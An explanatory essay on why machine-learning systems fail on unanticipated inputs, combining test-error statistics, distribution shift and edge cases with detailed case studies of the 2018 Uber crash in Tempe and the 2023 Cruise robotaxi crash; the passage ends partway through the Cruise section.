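# When real-world inputs were not anticipated: masks that fool face recognition, pedestrians outside crosswalks, and how such cases are found in advance

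## Why good test results do not cover inputs nobody planned for

An unanticipated input is one that a machine-learning system receives in use but that neither its training data nor its designers' rules covered. Such inputs can come from accidents or attacks. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A few months earlier, a security firm had presented a mask that it said could unlock a phone protected by Apple's Face ID. Companies test such systems at length before selling them or putting them on the road, and the results are often good. A little arithmetic about what a test measures shows how a system can get good results and still fail in these ways.

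A hypothetical camera at a toll gate sorts vehicles into cars, trucks and motorcycles so that the operator can charge each the right toll. Its software is a classifier, which takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers collect photographs and people label them, but nobody writes down what a truck looks like. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, averaged over all the labelled photographs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the statistical term for this average, empirical risk, and explains the hope that a low average on the collected examples will go with a low average on the whole population they came from.

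Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compares learned systems with conventional software for automatic braking, where the designer decides beforehand how the car responds to each radar reading and a reviewer can check the code against those decisions. A learned system has no such list, and its response to an untested input is determined only when that input arrives, after testing has ended.

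### What a held-out test guarantees

A program that stored every training photograph with its label would score perfectly on the training data but be useless on a photograph of a new vehicle. So engineers set part of the data aside, train on the rest, and count errors on the part they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

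Suppose the toll operator holds out 10,000 photographs and the classifier gets 300 of them wrong, an error rate of 3%. How far from 3% might the true rate lie, the rate over all the vehicles that could come through? Each photograph contributes a 1 (wrong) or a 0 (right), so the problem is the same as estimating a share of voters from a poll, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how misleading the poll can be. In the two-sided form that appears in *Testing for Overfitting* (2023), it amounts to this:

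P( |measured error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test items and ε is the margin. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So with 95% confidence, the true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, between 1.6% and 4.4%.

This result holds for any classifier, however complicated, and for any distribution of inputs. Its margin therefore has to be wide enough for the worst case, a classifier that is wrong half the time. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* uses a large-sample approximation to get a margin of 1 percentage point for the same 10,000 items. For a classifier whose true error rate is near 3%, that approximation gives about a third of a point. With either method, the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of photographs, so halving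 it takes four times as many.

The guarantee holds only if the test items are independent draws and the engineers settled on the classifier before seeing its results on them. The second condition often fails. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, and a developer who keeps whichever model scored best will underestimate its true error, sometimes by a lot. Evaluating the chosen model on a fresh test set fixes this problem.

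The remaining condition is that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test items. If it fails, testing on a fresh sample from the same source does not fix the problem. A distribution here is a process that produces examples, together with the probabilities of its outputs; the training distribution is the one that produced the examples a system learned from. As Lohn points out, engineers nearly always make the test set by splitting a single collection at random, so the test set shares any oddities of the collection. Dive into Deep Learning describes a self-driving car company that trained a detector to recognize the roadside, partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture.

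Mathematics cannot solve the general case either, in which the future may differ from the past in any way at all. The same chapter notes that no method could use the pictures alone to prepare a classifier for a future in which the pictures stay the same but every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. So any guarantee about new conditions has to assume something about how they relate to the old ones.

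### What an average leaves out

Suppose the test set is fresh, the classifier is fixed, and the world does not change. Suppose also that one input in 100,000 takes a form that the classifier always gets wrong. The chance that a test set of 10,000 items contains no input of this form is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90. But a fleet of vehicles that has 10 million encounters will meet such inputs about 100 times.

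Hoeffding's bound still holds in this case. A hundred errors in 10 million add one thousandth of a percentage point to the error rate, and the bound guarantees accuracy only to within 1.4 points. A tester needs about 300,000 items for a 95% chance of finding even one example, and one example is weak evidence about how the system will handle the next.

The error rate also counts all errors alike. A truck charged a car's toll and a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect each count as one error. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably not include a grand prize, since the odds are about 1 in 292 million per ticket, yet the grand prize is the outcome people care about. Severe crashes are also very rare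 per mile, and they are what people most want to know about.

Safety engineers therefore work with far lower failure rates. Lohn calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in a thousand hours, the least strict level he lists for aviation. A margin of 1.4 points, or even a third of a point, does not show whether a system is close to that accuracy.

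A common and often correct response to these problems is to ask for more representative data, meaning a sample whose frequencies match those of the setting it represents. For example, representative data would have immediately exposed the flaw in a blood test described in Dive into Deep Learning. A start-up developing the test for a disease of older men took its sick samples from patients and its healthy samples from university students, so a classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet without detecting the disease.

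A representative sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of containing an input that occurs once in 100,000. Hoeffding's bound requires a representative sample, but such a sample will usually miss inputs this rare. To make sure the test includes one, somebody has to think of it and collect it on purpose. The enriched sample then has the wrong frequencies. Statisticians can correct for that by weighting each example by its probability in the real setting divided by its probability in the collection. The correction fails for an input that the collection could never have contained, because the weight would require dividing by zero.

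### Four situations at the toll gate

**The frequencies change.** This is distribution shift in its plainest sense, a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs met in use. Let x be the photograph and y its correct label. In *covariate shift*, as Dive into Deep Learning defines it, the distribution of x changes while the correct label for any given x stays the same. In winter, for example, more vehicles arrive at dusk under a layer of snow, but trucks should still be labeled as trucks. In *label shift*, the distribution of y changes while each class looks as it did before, as when a port opens nearby and trucks go from a tenth of the traffic to a third. In *concept shift*, the relationship between x and y changes. If the toll authority rules that pickups now pay as trucks, the same photograph of a pickup needs a different label. These definitions don't specify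 what caused the shift. *Distribution Shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, treats names like "temporal" or "group" shift as a mostly separate classification, based on what varied rather than which probability changed.

**The input is rare but belongs to the same distribution.** A car passes a gate camera with a motorcycle strapped to its rear rack, and the classifier labels it "motorcycle". Cars like this passed the gate at the same low rate before the camera was installed, so the distribution has not shifted, and collecting more data at the same gate would eventually capture one.

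**The input fits none of the categories.** A woman rides up on a horse. The classifier returns "motorcycle" again because its list has no entry for "none of these", and ten million more photographs of cars, trucks and motorcycles would not change that. Hendrycks (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *Machine Learning Safety*, describes such inputs as semantically distinct from the training examples. He wants the system to detect the anomaly and express uncertainty, so that a person can step in or the system can proceed under a fail-safe policy. The line between this situation and the previous one is not sharp. If riders pass the gate once a month, a horse is a rare member of the distribution as well as a misfit, and the people who labelled the photographs must have decided how to handle it.

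**Someone chooses the input to cause an error.** For example, a trucker covers the front of his cab with a tarpaulin printed with a life-size photograph of a small car, and pays a third of the toll.

The tarpaulin is a different kind of problem, because how often an input occurs by chance no longer predicts how many errors it will cause. If one vehicle in 100,000 would fool the camera by chance, the operator loses a hundred tolls in 10 million. But a driver who has found out what fools the camera can use it on every trip, so that the camera gets his vehicle wrong nearly every time, and he can tell his friends. The probabilities used in the test described vehicles whose owners were not thinking about the camera, while this driver chooses his input to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Lohn points out that snow does not change the way it falls in order to interfere with an algorithm, while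 defences against attackers often fail once the attackers change what they do. Spammers likewise get past email filters by writing new messages unlike the ones a filter has learned to catch.

People can also change a model's inputs without meaning any harm. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender uses this pattern to approve loans, applicants will buy Oxfords, and the shoes will no longer predict repayment.

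Lohn offers a partial defence of designers worrying less about attacks. Anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason, and the law deals with the person who did it. The comparison works well enough for a toll gate, where the operator can fine the trucker, but badly for a lock such as Face ID, whose purpose is to keep out people who are trying to get in.

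### One term, several scopes

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call distribution shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and a later summary of their review, *Dataset Shifts*, lists four types, but usage still varies. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "distributional shift" for any change in the types of data a system receives, which would include both the snow and the horse. Huyen uses the term more narrowly in the lecture notes behind the 2022 book *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, listing edge cases and data distribution shifts as separate causes of failure.

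Hendrycks separates unusual events that the training data did not capture from shifts in the underlying environment. But within a few pages he also uses "adversarial distribution shift" to describe a set of ordinary photographs, which he and his colleagues had picked because a common type of image classifier performed poorly on them. Writers do not classify attacks consistently either. Inputs unlike those in training are usually called out-of-distribution inputs, and Lohn counts adversarial examples as in effect a subset of these. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

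These differences matter when someone claims to have solved the problem. A method that is robust to distribution shift, such as snow at dusk, may not help with the motorcycle on the rack, because that case involves no distribution shift.

### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case is a rare input, or a rare combination of ordinary features, that calls for different behaviour. In traffic, most edge cases are combinations. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole up, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains thousands of people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined, and ordinary things can be combined in a practically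 unlimited number of ways.

Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical maker of driverless taxis that trains them to brake for a human face close to the windshield. This works well on the test track. Then city buses begin to carry advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and taxis across the country brake for the singer's printed face. Faces and bus advertisements are both common, but the maker had not planned for the combination.

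Koopman's definition of an edge case is wider than the one above. He counts anything the training data under-represent, including common objects that happen to be missing from the data, such as high-visibility vests when the data collectors avoided construction zones. He even says that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it has met an edge case. This definition helps engineers decide what data to collect next, but it makes "the car met an edge case" nearly equivalent to "the car made a mistake", so the phrase can't explain or excuse the mistake. An account of an incident needs to state both how rare the input was in the world and how rare it was in the training data.

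The long tail consists of many kinds of events that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd vehicle, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. Together they make up 1% of traffic. A test set of 10,000 vehicles will contain about a hundred odd ones, from some 95 of the thousand kinds, and the other 905 or so kinds will be absent. Collecting more examples of those 95 kinds and retraining the classifier removes at most a tenth of the problem. In the next 10 million encounters, the fleet will still meet about 90,000 vehicles of kinds that were not in the test. In practice, some kinds are far rarer than others, so each round of collecting tends to yield less than the one before.

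### Anticipated by whom?

An "unanticipated" input can mean one that the data contained nothing like, or one that the designers never thought of, and either can be true without the other. A large collection of street photographs may include a few riders on horseback that no engineer ever noticed, and a classifier trained on them may still classify such riders correctly. Designers who have no photographs of horses may still write a rule that sends anything the classifier is unsure about to a human clerk. A designer may also think of horses and mention them in a meeting, but then neither collect the photographs nor write the rule. The system is then no better prepared for a horse than if nobody had mentioned one.

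How responsible designers are for a failure depends on what they could have known. They may have been unaware of the input that caused it, or they may have known about it and accepted the risk. Some inputs are *unforeseeable*, meaning that no competent person could have listed them at the time of design. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of an advertising model built before the iPad existed, which could have no data on iPads. Its designers could still have listed a broader category, "a device that does not exist yet", and planned a cautious default for when the system cannot rely on its normal output. Truly unforeseeable inputs are probably rarer than press statements suggest.

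Other inputs are *foreseeable but omitted*, such as rain in a desert city or pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe. Someone with ordinary experience of the setting would have named them within minutes, but they never made it into the data or the rules for lack of time, money or attention.

Still others are *known and accepted*. The toll operator learns about the motorcycles on racks, counts a hundred complaints a year, and decides that refunds cost less than retraining. That is a legitimate choice. In Koopman's view, too, developers need to catch enough edge cases that people are willing to live with the remaining risk, not every edge case. Judging whether they have caught enough requires estimating how many surprises are left, which is a hard statistical problem. It also matters whether the party accepting the risk is the one that bears it. The toll operator pays for its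 own refunds, but a car company accepts risks on behalf of the pedestrians who could be hit.

Sorting real incidents into these groups is harder than defining the groups, and people make mistakes in both directions. Arnold and Toner observe that many past accidents look obvious afterwards although nobody saw them coming, while in many others people dismissed a known risk. An investigator who already knows the outcome will tend to find it foreseeable. A company whose car was in a publicized accident has an incentive to call it unforeseeable, and Koopman complains that public-relations departments use "edge case" to dismiss such incidents. The best evidence available is a dated record from before the accident, such as a hazard list, a bug report or a label in the training set, because it shows what somebody had already thought of.

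## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 on the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She was walking a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. The system was still in development, so Uber put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but the operator's phone was streaming a television show.

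The fullest accounts are two reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report, and the *Vehicle Automation Report* is a shorter technical document on the software.

The crash happened in conditions that Uber had planned for. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. Uber's domain covered mapped city streets at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in anything short of heavy rain or snow. That evening the road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the car was doing about 44 mph. Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times.

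### The last six seconds

The car had a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, along with eight radars and a ring of cameras. The software combined their data to detect and track objects and to label each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" if it was unknown. It then predicted the path of each detected road user. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the system changed its plan.

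Herzberg came from the median on the car's left. She crossed the beginnings of two left-turn lanes and the left through lane, then entered the right lane, where the car was. The timeline below follows the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the system or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
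| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static; not in the car's path | Handles her as a new object with no history and no velocity |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | No change of plan |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane | Drops the history at each switch |
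| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No change of plan |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; emergency; one-second hold on braking begins |
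| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Hold ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car slowed slightly from 1.5 seconds onward because it was approaching an intersection where its route turned right, not in response to Herzberg.

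### Why detection did not lead to braking

The software predicted each object's path from its tracking history, which recorded where the sensors had already located it, and a goal that depended on its label. If the software labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it normally assigned the goal of travelling along that lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's history and treated the object as new. In *What's my role?*, a study of who was responsible for what in the crash, Ryan et al. (2024) attribute the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path to this loss of history. The NTSB's timeline lists five label changes, plus several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

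The discarded positions would have been useful for predicting Herzberg's path. Based on the NTSB's lane widths and its description of her position, she moved from about 3 m to about 6 m from the median curb between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, a brisk walk of roughly 1.8 m/s. Continuing in a straight line at that pace, she would have been about 13 m from the curb at impact, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 m to about 14 m. This is a rough calculation made with hindsight, and real tracking data are noisier, but it works equally well for a pedestrian, a cyclist or a small car.

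Unlike the toll-gate classifier in the previous section, Uber's system had a label, "other", for objects it could not identify. The software assigned no goal to an object with that label. It assumed that the object would stay where it was, even in the road, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept detecting them and labeling them a pedestrian, but it never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian.

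Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, so it had some history of her movement. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it assigned to her seems to have outweighed that history, so retaining the history might not have been enough by itself, as long as the software had no goal that involved crossing.

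At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed the pedestrian fully in the car's path and switched to a different set of rules. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Engineers call this rate of change "jerk", and limiting it keeps the ride smooth by making the brakes come on gradually.

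When the system detected an emergency, it began *action suppression*. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because the system raised false alarms, which could have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

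When the second ended, the system checked again. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Together these rules left very little room for hard braking. An emergency meant a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve. A second later, the car would be nearly 20 m closer, and such braking would be even less adequate unless the obstacle had moved out of the way. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

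### When braking had to begin

The two limits determine the last moment at which the system could have stopped the car by itself. At the first detection the car was moving at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 m/s. With deceleration building up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². During that time the car loses ½ · 5 · 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels

19.8 · 1.4 − (5 · 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.4 m

It then brakes at a constant 7 m/s² from 14.9 m/s to a standstill, which takes a further

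14.9² / (2 · 7) ≈ 15.9 m

The total is about 41 m. A car at 19.8 m/s covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin at least that long before impact. The car was already slowing a little for its turn, so the deadline was perhaps a tenth of a second earlier.

At that moment, the system predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane in the same direction as the car, so it had no reason to brake. It kept this prediction for another 0.6 seconds. It then predicted a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it. The software did not predict a collision until 0.9 seconds after the deadline.

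Much gentler braking would have been enough when the radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 m ahead. Stopping within that distance takes an average deceleration of less than 2 m/s², about what a driver uses for a red light.

When the one-second delay began, the car was going 43.2 mph and, judging from the recorded speeds, had about 22 m to go. Even if the system had braked immediately within Uber's limits, the car would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking force from building up in time. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. This is a large difference for a pedestrian because the risk of death rises steeply with speed.

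The car could brake harder than either limit allowed. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate, stopping from 43.2 mph takes about 21 m, so if the brakes had acted instantly, the car would in theory have stopped just short of her.

### What might have prevented the crash

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake by itself when a collision was imminent. Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was engaged. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

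After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle in 20 ways and assumed that the sensors worked ideally and the driver did nothing. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variants and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the variants without a collision, slowing the car gave her enough time to walk out of its way, so braking could start later than the 2.1 seconds calculated above.

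Volvo had an interest in this result, and assuming ideal sensors rules out the kind of perception problems that Uber's system had. The result also seems optimistic given the NTSB's ratings for Volvo's system, which could respond to pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. Slowing from about 44 mph to less than 10 requires a reduction of more than about 34 mph.

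A physical test provides better evidence. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across its path. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, though 17 out of 20 is not a reliable probability.

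Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit. It had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but that was at 25 mph, where a system has more time to check what it has detected than at 45 mph.

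Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. This version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, about twice the time it needed.

The rerun has the same weakness as a test on training data. The engineers who wrote the new software had spent months studying this crash, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians crossing midblock. The rerun also can't show which change made the difference, because the new version included several. The new rules for goals and braking do not explain why the software now got the label right. That may be because Uber had also changed how the system combined data from its sensors.

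An attentive operator could also have prevented the crash. Four days later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

This estimate appears cautious. The NTSB calculated that a full-force stop from 44 mph would take 2.1 seconds, which matches the deadline for Uber's system only by coincidence. It seems to have assumed that the operator had to start braking that long before impact. But the car travels only about 21 m during such a stop, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. Even allowing for the time the brakes take to act, she probably had somewhat longer than the NTSB stated.

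### Could the car see jaywalkers?

The crash is usually summarised as a failure to recognise jaywalkers. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2019) said the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". RTÉ's *Uber self-driving car software did not recognise jaywalkers* went further, citing regulators as saying that the car failed to recognise the woman it hit as a pedestrian *because* she was jaywalking. The allegation still appears in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which quotes an account in which the alleged flaw in Uber's technology is "not recognising the jaywalking pedestrian".

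In an earlier account of the crash, the car did not detect her at all. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), which appeared two months after the crash, called it "shocking and still unknown" why Uber's systems had missed her. The paper applied off-the-shelf recognition software to the dashboard-camera footage that Uber had released, and cited an Intel study in which the company's Mobileye system detected her one second before impact.

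That footage was a poor basis for judging the car. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found considerably better visibility than the video suggested. The car also had radar and lidar, which work in the dark. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash.

The jaywalking explanation comes from the NTSB's wording. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report has nearly the same sentence. Read literally, this wording means that the system mislabeled her because there was no crosswalk.

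The common summary of the crash is right that the system's design made no provision for people who cross midblock, but wrong to suggest that the car could not detect them. The NTSB states in its analysis that the system could detect and identify pedestrians. The classifier used lidar, radar and camera data, and the NTSB's account mentions crosswalks only in connection with the goals the system assigned. The NTSB gives three separate reasons why the system wrongly predicted the pedestrian's path: it failed to label her correctly, it discarded her tracking history, and it could not assign her the goal of jaywalking. The software could have predicted her crossing if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

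The summary also leaves out the NTSB's probable cause, which was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last such glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

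Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. According to research the NTSB cites, people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rarer. A good safety record can therefore make the person monitoring the car less watchful. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into the Uber car. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, after installing a tablet that made it easier to log events.

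Uber also had evidence that operators were not always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used footage from cameras inside the cars to catch 18 of them breaking its phone policy. But supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's footage before the crash.

The NTSB does not assign legal liability, and no court has decided Uber's. According to Ryan et al., prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan et al. regret the settlement because a trial could have tested important questions about civil liability for such systems.

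### Distribution shift or a missing requirement?

A requirement is missing when nobody specified what the system must do in a situation it would encounter, and the remedy is to write that rule. Distribution shift is a different fault, which calls for different data or a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The evidence for distribution shift is the system's changing labels. In just over four seconds, it labelled one person a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching between labels several times. A classifier might well do this if its training data contained few people pushing bicycles across a road at night. The label "bicycle" was partly right because the person was pushing one, but people who push bicycles move differently from people who ride them.

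*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, reads the crash partly in this way. It describes repeated misclassification together with weak oversight, and its suggested remedies include out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data while the system runs, and a cautious fallback. A monitor that treated a rapidly changing label as a reason to slow down could have acted well before the 2.1-second deadline. (The survey's remark that "emergency braking was disabled" merges two facts: Uber had switched off Volvo's system, and it had restricted its own.)

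The NTSB's documents describe the software's rules but not the data used to train its classifier. Without knowing how many people pushing bicycles were in the training set, nobody can tell whether the distribution had shifted. The training set may have included many such people, and the classifier may still have performed badly on them.

The NTSB's description of the setting suggests that little had changed. The fleet had driven around this route about 50,000 times, and the operators investigators interviewed said they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the system was driving. One day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of the road, although there was no sidewalk. A nearby concert probably raised the numbers that day. Next to the crash site, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not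 to cross. Herzberg's crossing therefore seems to have been a rare input from the same distribution, like the motorcycle on the rack in the toll-gate example, though perhaps not a very rare one.

The argument that a requirement was missing rests on the rules people at Uber chose. They decided that the software would discard an object's history when its label changed, treat unknown objects as stationary, and assign no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. A larger or more representative training set would not have changed those rules. It might still have prevented the crash by producing a steady label of "pedestrian", but the car's safety would then have depended on the classifier never changing its label. No developer should expect that, and the NTSB considers object identification challenging for any automated driving system.

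In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object to treating the recognition error as the main problem. In their view, cars like this one were in effect undergoing a public beta test, so everyone should have expected them to fail, and there was not adequate protection for when they did. They overstate the NTSB's support for this view when they write that it declared Uber's safety culture the official cause, since the NTSB listed that as a contributing factor. But the NTSB reasoned similarly about the technology, accepting that a system in development will have limitations and judging Uber by how well it had guarded against them.

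The evidence fits "missing requirement" better than distribution shift. Better rules alone might have saved Herzberg, even with the same unstable labels, and Uber could have written them before the crash without collecting more data. One such rule, keeping an object's past positions when its label changes, is an ordinary precaution in software known to mislabel objects. Distribution shift may still explain the wrong labels, and a better classifier alone might also have saved her.

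The crash was also foreseeable, in the sense defined in the previous section. Before the crash, Uber's training programme included closed-course exercises in which operators practised watching for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies. So some people at the company had thought of midblock crossings and prepared operators for them, but the software had no corresponding goal for pedestrians crossing there.

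Uber arguably accepted the risk knowingly and relied on the operator to protect against it. The NTSB came close to saying this when it faulted the company for not adequately managing an "anticipated safety risk". If so, Uber accepted the risk on behalf of people like Herzberg, then weakened the protection by removing the second operator and seldom checking on the remaining one.

In a statement added to the NTSB's final report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg refused to call the crash an accident and described it as "predictable and avoidable". He pointed out that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70% happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. A test car may rarely meet a person crossing midblock at night, but such crossings account for a large share of pedestrian deaths.

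## Robotaxis without a driver: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Uber's test car in Tempe had someone in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began offering rides in San Francisco in September 2021 with nobody in that seat. When one of its robotaxis had a problem, the software had to handle it without human help until a contractor in Arizona connected to the car's cameras and microphones.

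On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators afterwards, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two reports. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, because the company wanted to win back the trust of regulators and the public.

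### A pedestrian thrown into the next lane

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street, with the Nissan on the left. The light turned green and both drove across the intersection. On the far side, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

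The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

The robotaxi's lidar detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her all the way across the robotaxi's lane. From 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and for the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's planned route and, according to Exponent, did not account for the possibility that the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. This looks like a missing requirement, much like the lack of a midblock-crossing goal in Uber's software.

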